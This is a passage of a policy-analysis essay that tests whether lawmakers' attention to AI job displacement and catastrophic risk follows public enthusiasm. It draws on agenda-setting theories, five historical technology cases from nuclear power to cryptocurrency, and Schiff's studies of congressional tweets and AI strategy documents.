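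Institutions created while the public is interested can therefore keep working after that interest fades, and where they do, premise 3 is false. If a state has passed a law on frontier models and assigned an office to enforce it, the office will still receive companies' reports in a year when no voter mentions AI. Job displacement would need its own institution, since an office that reviews safety reports has no reason to track job losses. For both dangers, it matters whether legislators act before public interest fades.

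An institution may survive but change its purpose. Under Peters and Hogwood's definition, a new organisation can count as a successor because it serves the same people, even if it deals with a different problem. For example, a government could replace an office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities with one that helps the same companies export their models. This would count as a succession, even though attention to catastrophic risk would have fallen.

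### Criticisms of Downs

Critics have most often objected that Downs understated the role of institutions. *Political Attention to Environmental Issues* (Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries, 2009) tracked attention to the environment in a Dutch newspaper, coalition agreements, the annual Queen's speech, and legislation. Attention in the agreements and speeches peaked around 1989 and later declined. Environmental laws did not decline as far, and their share of all legislation grew as politicians talked about the subject less.

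Downs could reply that he had said the same thing, since the new institutions almost always survive in his last stage. The disagreement is then about emphasis. The Dutch evidence also has another explanation, because some of the laws put European Union directives into effect. Dutch ministers may have kept legislating because the EU required it, not because their own institutions had sustained attention to the subject.

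Another objection is that the public went on caring about the environment. Five years after Downs's essay, 47% of Americans thought the government was spending too little on it and 11% thought too much, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*. In *The Countryside in 1980*, Clifford and Lowe (1980) found that alarm had diminished in Britain but support for the environmental movement was still strong.

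These findings are compatible with the cycle, which concerns how much people think about a problem, not what they want done about it. *Public opinion on the environment*, a later article in Resources, says that large majorities of Americans were committed to a healthy environment but had turned their attention to other things. According to the political blog Power Line, Downs expected interest in the environment to last longer than interest in most issues. If AI follows the same course, most Americans could keep telling pollsters that the government should protect workers from AI years after they stop asking candidates about it.

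The charge that the theory is circular is harder to answer. If we can identify a peak only because interest later fell, the cycle describes the fall without explaining it. News coverage, public concern and bills also push each other up, so none of them is obviously the cause of the others. Downs's three conditions help because they allow a prediction before interest falls. But Downs required them to hold only "to some degree", and Peters and Hogwood noted that he was ambiguous about whether the cycle applies to most important problems or only to some.

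The theory also explains little about problems that outside events keep renewing. Peters and Hogwood observed that nobody could have expected the Second World War to fade through an attention cycle. AI could turn out to be this kind of problem if new systems keep causing new trouble.

The model still has defenders, including Petersen, who applies it to foreign policy and values it for being simple and easy to work with. It is a reasonable first guess about what the public will do, but it doesn't predict when, and other theories explain more about what legislators do in the meantime.

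### Limited room for public problems

People may stop paying attention to a problem because another has taken its place, even if they have learned nothing about the cost of solving it. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas", such as the news media, and each arena has a "carrying capacity". A front page has room for a handful of stories, and a committee can hold only so many hearings in a year.

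Drama helps a problem win attention, and the problem needs fresh drama to keep it. Attention from one institution also brings attention from others. For example, a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing, which reporters then cover.

As a result, problems fall into roughly three levels, according to Geels and Penna's summary of the theory, which Hudson quotes in *Celebrity status*. A few problems have celebrity status. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it. Most remain on the margins.

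One problem can quickly displace others from public attention, as terrorism did after the attacks of September 2001. Bosso and Guber report in *Maintaining Presence* that concern about the quality of the environment fell by 15 percentage points in the three years to 2004. Americans also became less worried about hunger, crime, drug use and race relations, although the attacks had done nothing to solve these problems. Rising unemployment and petrol prices also contributed to the decline by competing for the same limited attention.

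On this theory, a fall in enthusiasm for AI matters only if it changes how dramatic AI's harms seem. Hostility generally makes them more dramatic, because angry people hold protests and bring lawsuits. Attention to the harms should then rise until something more dramatic happens elsewhere. Disappointment should make catastrophic risk less dramatic and so reduce attention to it. If people lose interest altogether, both dangers would drop out of the top level, but trade unions might keep job displacement at the middle level, and safety researchers might keep catastrophic risk there.

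### Policy windows

A problem can get widespread attention and still not lead to a law. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon's 1984 theory divides policymaking into three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when someone can bring the three streams together.

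Proposals usually have to exist before a policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before officials have had time to design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a window can close because the crisis passes, an important official leaves, people think the problem has been fixed, or specialists fail to agree on one proposal. Signé adds that a window can close before there is enough evidence that a solution works, which is a particular difficulty with a new technology.

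An issue can evidently make a good deal of progress in national politics before the wider public gets excited about it. American pollution policy is one example. *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* (1996) uses Kingdon's model to trace how air and water pollution went from a local issue to a national one during the 1950s. This was before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the book on pesticides that many people credit with starting the environmental movement, and at least a decade before the surge of interest that Downs wrote about.

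Gary Mucciaroni, whom Guber quotes, objected that Kingdon's theory neglected political institutions, which shape what political actors do. He thought the theory was most useful for the United States, where power is fragmented and coalitions are often temporary.

In Kingdon's terms, a fall in enthusiasm for AI is a change in the national mood, which can open or close a policy window. When a window opens, the laws that pass depend on which proposals are ready. If voters turn against AI when legislators have a dozen model bills on data centres but no agreed plan for displaced workers, legislators will probably pass laws on data centres. The state laws that Brennen counted in the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. Disappointment with AI would tend to close the window for catastrophic risk, because the crisis would seem to have passed. Specialists who kept drafting bills in the meantime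 would be better prepared for the next window.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

In 1993, Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain why government policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. The theories discussed earlier might instead lead us to expect policy attention to rise and fall fairly smoothly.

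Breeman and colleagues describe how government attention to a problem can stay low for years and then rise suddenly. A small group of officials and specialists often has a "policy monopoly", meaning they control an issue and share a way of describing it. They may treat pesticides, for example, as a technical question about crop yields. Rules and habits slow change, so warnings can accumulate for years without visible effect. Critics who get nowhere with the agency in charge can try another venue, such as a court, a legislature or the press, and describe pesticides there as poison in children's food. If this description spreads to other venues, attention jumps.

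Researchers look for this pattern in the changes from one year to the next. If friction is strong, most changes should be tiny and a few should be enormous. One measure is kurtosis:

mean of (*x* − *m*)⁴ / *s*⁴ − 3

Here *x* is the change in a given year, *m* is the average change and *s* is the standard deviation. The result is 0 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme changes are more common. Breeman and colleagues found a value of 2.90 for the environment's share of articles in the Dutch newspaper, so big jumps were more common than in a normal distribution.

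The Dutch coalition agreements show similar jumps. The environment first appeared in 1971 and received far less attention in the next agreement. Attention to it rose steeply in 1989, after the government presented its first national environmental plan and a coalition broke down over an environmental issue. It then fell again, but not to zero.

This theory implies that public enthusiasm for AI could decline for years without affecting policy attention, because the people in charge of AI policy would carry on as before. If the decline came from hostility, it would give critics a better chance in new venues. A town council that would once have welcomed a data centre might hold an angry hearing about it, and a state legislature might start discussing AI as a threat to wages instead of a source of growth. Attention to harms could then rise suddenly. Disappointment might break a different monopoly.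 In this theory's terms, Leicht worries that safety specialists would lose their hold on frontier AI policy once the public decided that the specialists had exaggerated.

### Focusing events

A single event sometimes changes the agenda. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, all sudden calamities that made the public and policymakers notice a problem at the same time and often demand a solution.

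In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled huge quantities of oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Public outrage at the damage ended a deadlock that had held up oil spill legislation in Congress for fourteen years. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete policy results, which Birkland attributes to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised debate.

News organisations and politicians also affect how much an event matters. Breeman and colleagues found that Al Gore's film about global warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, set off a surge of coverage in the Dutch newspaper they studied, but only after its Dutch premiere. Earlier screenings in the United States and at Cannes had hardly any effect.

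If focusing events drive attention, public enthusiasm beforehand matters less than the events themselves. People who had not thought about AI for two years would think about it the morning after an AI system shut down a city's hospitals. Their earlier enthusiasm might still affect how they explained the event. A hostile public would be quick to blame AI, while a disappointed one might see an ordinary software failure.

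Events of this kind are more likely to draw attention to catastrophic risk than to job displacement. Breeman and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish problems that "creep" onto the agenda from those that "crash" onto it. Job displacement is more likely to creep, because jobs usually disappear a few at a time, in different firms and for reasons that employers dispute. An exception would be a bank dismissing ten thousand people in one day and announcing that AI would do their work.

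### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose that Americans become steadily more hostile to AI until 2028, when a severe recession begins for unrelated reasons. On Hilgartner and Bosk's theory, the recession would take the attention that AI's harms had been getting. But Downs noted that parts of a faded problem can become attached to the problem that replaces it. Job displacement could easily become attached to the recession, since candidates would be talking about unemployment every day. Catastrophic risk would probably lose attention on either theory, because it couldn't be tied to a recession in this way.

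The recession might make less difference if critics of AI had already won over some committees and agencies. Baumgartner and Jones's account implies that these bodies would keep their new approach to AI until something disrupted them. Peters and Hogwood's figures partly support this, since most of the organisations in their data outlived the excitement that produced them.

The accounts also conflict on timing. Premise 1 implies that policy attention should decline as public attention does, and Downs's gradual fourth stage suggests something similar. With friction, policy attention might stay level for years and then change within months. If Congress held as many hearings on AI in 2026 as in 2024 while enthusiasm fell, that would count against premise 1 but not against Baumgartner and Jones, who expect long periods without much change. This makes their theory hard to test on AI, because ChatGPT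 has been in use for only four years, whereas the Dutch environmental record covers more than forty.

Birkland and Kingdon differ over how much an event can do on its own, and oil spills provide a useful comparison. Like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010 was highly visible, but Guber reports that it had no demonstrable effect on American energy policy. The debate was mostly about making BP clean up the oil and compensate Gulf coast residents. Within a year the government had allowed deepwater drilling to resume.

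Kingdon's theory explains the difference better than visible damage does, since both spills caused plenty of damage. By 1989 Congress had been arguing over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, so it already had proposals that dealt with what had gone wrong. In 2010 reformers hoped that a spill would turn the country away from oil, a much larger change, and people feared that higher oil prices would make a weak economy worse. After an AI disaster, legislators would likewise find it easiest to pass a bill they already had that dealt with the immediate cause. If someone used a stolen model to help attack a power station, legislators might pass rules on how companies guard their models without addressing jobs or systems that evade human control.

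## What happened when enthusiasm for earlier technologies fell

Governments reacted differently to each of five earlier shifts in attitudes toward a technology. Americans turned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many Europeans turned against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. AI disappointed British research funders in 1973, and cryptocurrency disappointed its buyers in 2022. During the 1960s, Americans largely stopped worrying that automation would take their jobs, although they had not turned against the machines.

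### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. Twenty years later most thought it dangerous, according to Baumgartner and Jones's *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book. The change was mainly a growth in hostility, since few opponents doubted that a reactor could supply a city with electricity.

The research behind the book measured attention using congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of popular magazines (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, *Studying Policy Dynamics*). Baumgartner and Jones also judged whether the coverage was favourable. It became mostly critical in the late 1960s, and congressional hearings became more frequent and more critical in the following years. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, by Cohen and Lichter, similarly describes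 hearings becoming more common as public opinion grew more negative.

The tone of hearings matters because enthusiasm can produce them too. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish a "wave of enthusiasm", during which governments build institutions to promote a technology, from a "wave of criticism", which can destroy those institutions. *House Republicans put nuclear energy back on the agenda* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee planned a hearing in January 2026 on how Congress could help companies build more reactors and whether safety measures were sufficient. In a simple count, this hearing would carry the same weight as a hostile one from 1975.

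Critics of nuclear power first had to get around the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills from 1946 to 1977 (Congressional Research Service, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*). Other committees could still hold hearings that were not about a bill. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) studied all hearings on nuclear power and three other issues between 1945 and 1986, and argued that ambitious committee chairs use such hearings to claim subjects that belong to rival committees.

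Around 1970, American regulators began taking much longer to approve nuclear reactors. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that construction permits issued before July 1971 had taken 14 months on average, compared with 40 months for applications already under review at that date and 33 months for those filed afterwards.

That month, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had to write its own environmental impact statements. The following January, the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which lasted 18 months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Congress then abolished the commission and gave its regulatory duties to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which started work in 1975. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

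Regulators became stricter before most of the public turned against nuclear power. In 1971, eight years before the accident at Three Mile Island, 58% of Americans polled would have accepted a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). This is the reverse of premise 1, in which policymakers follow the public. Local groups, dissenting scientists and lawyers had already won officials' attention.

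They did so even though they lost most of their arguments. In a 1979 study that Benson summarises, Linda Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when someone objected that a plant might not prevent or contain an accident. Cohen attributed the delays mainly to regulators' own doubts about safety, not to obstruction.

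Opponents of nuclear power sometimes campaigned against a danger other than the one they feared most. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts that citizen groups feared an explosion but could not find respectable technical support for that fear. They argued instead about low levels of radiation from normal operation, and in 1971 the commission proposed stricter limits on that radiation. Separate hearings on accidents came only after the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, challenged the reactor cooling systems.

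The stricter regulation had causes other than hostility. The environmental law behind the 1971 ruling applied to every federal agency, so permits would probably have taken longer even if reactors had remained popular. Benson also found that reviews were already lengthening in the late 1960s, but acknowledged that the data cannot establish what caused the delays. High interest rates, weak demand and cost overruns contributed to the industry's later decline. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) found only partial support for Baumgartner and Jones's model in Britain.

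American opponents of nuclear power could also object in federal licensing proceedings, because every reactor needed a licence. A company needs no such licence to train an AI model, but it often needs local permission to build a data centre, which may be one reason so much hostility to AI has been directed at data centres.

### Genetically modified crops

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by transferring genes into plants, for instance to make maize resistant to insects. Americans and Europeans reacted very differently to GM crops.

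*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) analysed 767 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. Coverage reached a small peak of 31 articles in 1987, fell below 20 a year for most of the 1990s, and rose to 155 in 2000. That September, campaigners announced that they had found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and StarLink's developer faced estimated losses of $100 million.

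American regulation of GM food barely changed. Representative Dennis Kucinich repeatedly introduced bills to require labels, and all of them failed. In polls, the public was hardly more concerned than before, so hostility remained largely confined to activists. We therefore can't infer from this case what Congress would have done if most voters had been angry.

Nisbet and Huge partly blame competition for attention. The taco shell story broke seven weeks before a presidential election, and even in 2000 the two newspapers published 403 articles on nuclear energy, well over twice as many as on GM crops. Business reporters, who tended to write about markets and regulations rather than political conflict, wrote 32% of the GM articles between 2000 and 2002, while political reporters wrote only 12%.

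Earlier policy also made change harder. In 1986 the Reagan administration had divided responsibility for biotechnology among existing agencies without creating new regulations. The agencies considered risks to health and the environment, but not social effects. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed a genetically engineered hormone that makes cows produce more milk, it ruled that it could not refuse approval on the grounds of economic or social harm. An AI regulator with a similar mandate could block a model for helping people make weapons, but not for putting accountants out of work.

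In Europe hostility was much more widespread, and the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM products. It never announced this policy formally, and sources give different dates for it. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* gives June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, the American complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) dated the policy from October 1998. Greens/EFA's *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables*, a statement by a European Parliament group that opposes GM crops, says that the delays in approvals ended in 2004 with new EU rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

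A count of new laws would miss most of this freeze, because officials imposed it by not making decisions. The WTO panel found undue delay in the approval of 24 of the 27 products that the complaining countries had identified, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US trade representative's office. The office's fact sheet also reports that six member states had their own bans. The ruling changed little for shoppers. GM foods were still hard to find in the EU four years later, as Lieberman and Zito observed in *Contested Frames*.

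The contrast between Europe and the United States suggests that widespread hostility makes governments stricter, but the two also differed in other ways. European governments had involved consumer, labour and environmental groups in decisions about biotechnology from early on. Mad cow disease had recently damaged trust in food regulators, especially in Britain. Some European farmers also stood to gain from less American competition.

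### British AI research after the Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. Lighthill worked on fluid dynamics and had no stake in AI. In his 1973 report, he accepted the value of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. But he thought the research meant to connect the two, mostly on robots, had achieved little of what its advocates had promised.

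One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that can make any of 10 moves at each step must consider 10 options to look one move ahead, but 10 billion sequences to look ten moves ahead. Methods that solved toy problems were therefore often useless for real ones.

Scientists and funders, rather than the public, were disappointed. The council cut its support, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities. American funders were also losing patience. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency ended a grant of about $3 million a year for speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University.

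The Lighthill report can't have caused all of these cuts. In 1969 Congress had told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and the British government was pressing for more practical research in general. The cuts were also temporary. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million of public and private money into advanced computing, including AI, largely because it feared Japanese competition.

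Disappointment with AI did little to weaken policy on its dangers, because almost none existed. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines than itself, but no government had an office to deal with that possibility. Legislators were more concerned about computers that already worked. People could fear government databases whether or not they expected machines to become intelligent. Sweden passed a national law on computerised personal records in 1973, and the Watergate scandal helped the Privacy Act pass in the United States in 1974.

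The episode is more informative about budgets than about laws. Research councils can stop renewing grants soon after a bad report, while a statute usually stays in force until a legislature repeals it. If governments became disappointed with AI, they could cut their funding for safety research along with the rest of the field, even if existing laws survived.

### Cryptocurrency after the collapse of FTX

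FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after it could not return customers' money. Bitcoin had lost about three quarters of its value in a year. Many buyers were disappointed, and those who had lost their savings were also hostile, particularly once it became clear that FTX had misused customers' deposits.

Three congressional committees held hearings on the collapse within five weeks. Regulators also became more active. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, brought 46 enforcement actions over cryptocurrency in 2023, up from 30 in 2022, according to the consulting firm Cornerstone Research.

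Disappointment increased attention here because the product's failure was itself the harm. A comparable AI case would be a crash in which pension funds lost money on overvalued companies. Congress would probably hold hearings on fraud and investors' losses, but they might not cover displaced workers or systems that evade human control, since these problems mostly arise when AI works well.

Attention did not quickly lead to a statute. Before the collapse, senators from both parties had proposed a bill to give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another financial regulator, more authority over cryptocurrency. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lobbied for the bill, and it stalled after the scandal. The main federal statute, the GENIUS Act, became law in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value (usually one dollar), and requires issuers to back them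 fully with safe assets.

By the time the GENIUS Act passed, bitcoin had risen above $100,000, but the public had not become enthusiastic again. Pew found in 2024 that 63% of American adults had little or no confidence in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency. The renewed enthusiasm came mainly from investors and politicians. The industry wanted the law because clear rules would make stablecoins more respectable. Political committees funded by the industry had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and President Trump had campaigned as its ally. Support from investors, politicians and the industry may explain the Act's timing better than any change in public mood.

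European Union negotiators agreed on a broad cryptocurrency law in June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, and the EU formally adopted it in 2023. The scandal may have made the law look wise, but cryptocurrency was already on the EU's agenda.

### The American automation debate of the 1960s

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automatic machinery and computers would cause mass unemployment. President Kennedy told reporters in February 1962 that maintaining full employment while automation replaced workers was the decade's major domestic challenge. A month later he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which authorised about $435 million over three years, largely to retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

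The alarm continued for several years. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum titled *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers were breaking the link between work and income, and it proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr.

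The commission's 1966 report found that output per hour of work had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the preceding decades. Growth had accelerated, but not enough to make work scarce. The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services, and concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. It still proposed a guaranteed minimum income and an initial 500,000 public service jobs. Congress adopted neither proposal at the time.

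Americans had not lost enthusiasm for computers, and companies were buying more of them. Unemployment is a better explanation for the decline in attention.

| Year | Average unemployment (%) | Federal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | A House subcommittee holds hearings on automation and unemployment |
| 1962 | 5.5 | Manpower Development and Training Act |
| 1964 | 5.2 | Congress creates the commission |
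| 1966 | 3.8 | The commission reports |
| 1971 | 5.9 | Emergency Employment Act pays for public service jobs |

By the time the commission reported, employers in many places were short of workers. A tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, much as the commission's diagnosis implied. Congress paid for public service jobs only after unemployment rose again.

But unemployment can't fully explain this. It averaged 8.5% in 1975, yet automation did not regain the political attention it had in 1962. People had other causes to blame, especially the oil shock and the recession that followed. Politicians seem to focus on automation only when jobs are scarce and they have a reason to connect the shortage with machines. The commission may have weakened that connection, but unemployment was already low when its report appeared, so the report's effect is hard to separate from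 that of low unemployment. The Vietnam War and civil rights were also competing for attention.

Funding for training continued after policymakers had largely stopped discussing automation, but its purpose changed. From the mid-1960s the training programme focused more on poor people who had trouble finding any work and less on experienced workers whom machines had replaced. In 1973 Congress replaced it with a broader employment programme.

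### What the cases can show about AI

American regulators examined nuclear reactors more closely as the public turned against them, so a fall in enthusiasm does not always reduce attention to a technology's harms. Attention to lost jobs can also fade without a loss of enthusiasm for the machines, as it did in the automation debate.

We can't estimate from these cases how often either outcome occurs. They are famous partly because something dramatic followed. Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain how powerful industries lose, so nuclear power was a natural choice. Researchers would be less likely to write a book about a technology that became unpopular without any politician noticing. Even choosing cases at random would not help much with so few of them. If hostility led to stricter regulation for only half of all technologies, two technologies picked at random would both show that result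 a quarter of the time.

We also lack a proper comparison group of similar technologies that stayed popular, which we would need to find out what a fall in enthusiasm does. In 1966, for example, Congress passed a major law on vehicle safety while Americans were still enthusiastic about driving. Attention to a technology's harms can evidently rise without a fall in enthusiasm, so some of the increase in the nuclear case might have happened anyway.

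Studies of many issues at once can avoid part of this problem. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) compared American news coverage with congressional hearings and found that coverage has a greater effect when it surges suddenly, in a "media storm". Its data include quiet periods, which histories of famous controversies tend to leave out. But it measured the amount of coverage, not whether the public liked the subject.

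Public reactions to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident varied widely across Europe, and *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that the size of the reaction was unrelated to how badly radiation had affected each country. Congress's response to a reactor accident is therefore a poor basis for predicting its response to an AI accident.

The cases offer the weakest evidence on Leicht's worry that disappointment with AI would reduce attention to catastrophic risk. Britain had no policy on catastrophic AI risk to abandon in 1973, and cryptocurrency's main harm was financial loss. Neither case shows what happens when people stop believing in a technology whose greatest danger depends on its being powerful.

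AI is also harder to abandon now than it was in 1973, when few people outside laboratories used it. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* argues that companies build new technologies into infrastructure early, which makes even disappointing products hard to remove. A government that lost faith in AI today would still have to deal with the hospitals, banks and schools that depended on it. AI models also improve within months, much faster than reactors changed in the 1970s, so a new model could revive attention long before disappointed legislators had finished cutting a budget.

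## Whether policymakers' attention to AI follows the public's

If policymakers' attention to AI follows the public's, the public should turn against AI before regulators become stricter, and policymakers' attention should drop when the public moves on. With nuclear reactors, by contrast, regulators became stricter before most Americans turned against them.

### Tweets by the public and by Congress

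Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether policymakers' attention to AI followed the public's on Twitter between January 2017 and December 2019. Schiff measured the public's attention by counting tweets with the hashtag "#AI", and policymakers' attention by counting tweets about AI from members of Congress. Schiff also used *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence as a rough indicator of the national mood.

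Schiff then used lists of keywords to identify three frames, or ways of presenting the subject. The innovation frame covers economic growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers matters such as bias, inequality and safety, and the competition frame covers rivalry with China. A text can have more than one frame.

| Texts | All | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 925,642 | 242,804 | 189,640 |
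| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 417 | 413 | 187 |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 | 3,921 | 3,957 |

In a week when public tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI, or 22% more than its baseline. A similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. More AI coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with 13% more tweets about AI from Congress.

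These figures compare tweets from the same week, so they can't show who moved first. For that, Schiff used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is

*C*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*C*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*C*ₜ₋₂ + *p*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + *p*₂*P*ₜ₋₂ + *n*₁*N*ₜ₋₁ + *n*₂*N*ₜ₋₂ + error

Here *C* is the number of congressional tweets in a week, *P* the number of public tweets and *N* the number of newspaper articles. *P* and *N* each have an equation of the same form. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both zero, the public's recent tweets do not help predict the number of congressional tweets once we account for recent congressional tweets and newspaper articles. Otherwise, the public "leads" Congress in the statistical sense.

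Schiff found that Congress's attention to AI follows the public's. After a jump in public tweets about AI, the model predicts more congressional tweets over the following weeks, while a jump in congressional tweets has no clear effect on the public's attention. But public attention accounted for only 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

The public led Congress on AI in general and on the innovation frame, where the same-week increase was 20%. The increase for the ethics frame was 13% but could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.149), and the increase for the competition frame was close to zero. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side.

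The data don't support a conclusion this strong. The estimated effect was 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, a difference of 0.20. If we work back from the published *p*-values and treat the two estimates as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.26. So the public may well have influenced Congress's tweets about ethics as much as those about innovation, and Congress posted too little to tell.

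Congress's tweets about the ethics of AI are stronger evidence against premise 1. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in the ethics of AI from somewhere other than the people tweeting about it.

### Why prediction is not proof of cause

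The public's tweets could predict policymakers' tweets without influencing them if both groups react to the same event and the public reacts first. For example, enthusiasts might tweet about a new Google AI system the day it is announced, while a congressman's staff take ten days to write a post. Including newspaper coverage in the model only partly solves this problem, because many events that interest both groups never appear in the *New York Times*. Schiff warns against reading the results as causal and notes that the models leave out elections and focusing events.

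People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also unrepresentative of the public. Many probably work with AI or sell it, which would explain why they tweeted about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics. Schiff discusses an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which found that Congress's attention did not follow the general public's.

The study measures how much people talk about AI, which is what half of premise 1 requires, but not how powerful they think AI is or whether they like it. Its results also can't separate concern about job displacement from concern about catastrophic risk, because a tweet about machines taking jobs could be classified under either the innovation or the ethics frame, and there is no frame for catastrophic risk.

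The public may have an easier time getting state legislators' attention. *Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, covers all issues rather than AI alone. According to a summary by PoliSciData, state legislators responded to members of Congress and to the public in their own states, and less to regional news media. A change in public attention could therefore influence state legislators directly or through members of Congress.

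### Officials who rarely mention the public

Much of AI policy comes from unelected officials. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on its website, most from the executive branch. Innovation was the most common frame in 40 of them, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Nearly all the documents mentioned ethics, but more often in the introduction than in the proposals.

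Only 13 documents mentioned public opinion as a factor, and few gave any poll results. The documents' proposals for consulting industry or government experts often specified who should take part and sometimes set a deadline, while their proposals for consulting the public were much vaguer.

These documents rarely mentioned public controversies over AI, such as wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. About 96% of the focusing events they mentioned were what Schiff calls traditional, such as a technical advance, a program's victory at a game or a military development. Many documents recommended that workers learn new skills, but very few proposed changes to the social safety net for those who lost their jobs.

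Officials can commission a report because voters are worried without mentioning voters in it, so these counts may understate the public's influence. Schiff also coded all the documents alone, and another reader might have classified some differently. Still, in the years before ChatGPT, federal agencies seem to have taken their agenda mostly from experts, industry and each other.

Swedish politicians also left much of the early debate to experts. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them. Politicians wrote 14 by one count in the paper and 12 by another. None of the politicians' articles was about long-term risks such as human extinction. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because more people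 wrote about short-term risks.

Writing for a newspaper is a poor measure of policy attention, though, since a minister may work on AI every week without publishing an article. Much of the important lawmaking for Sweden was also happening in Brussels. But the public may follow politicians, a possibility that premise 1 leaves out. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, when Swedish voters took up the opinions of party representatives rather than the reverse.

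### What engages a state legislator

An experiment can test cause and effect. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

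Compared with a plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. If 100 offices would have responded to the plain email, about 134 would have responded to a story. The Living Library names two of the emails' subjects: competition between the United States and China, and the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom facial recognition software had misidentified. Legislators were as interested in the ethics of AI as in its economic side.

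These increases did not depend on any change in public opinion. A think tank can evidently get some of a legislator's attention with a good email, though clicking on a link shows only brief attention. Williams's story is about a mistake made by software, so it doesn't require anyone to think that AI is powerful. Legislators who are disappointed with AI might find it more convincing than enthusiastic ones would.

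The effect may be smaller now, because legislators who receive emails about AI every day have less reason to open another. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more likely to engage, and almost every state has since passed laws on AI.

### Industry as a rival explanation

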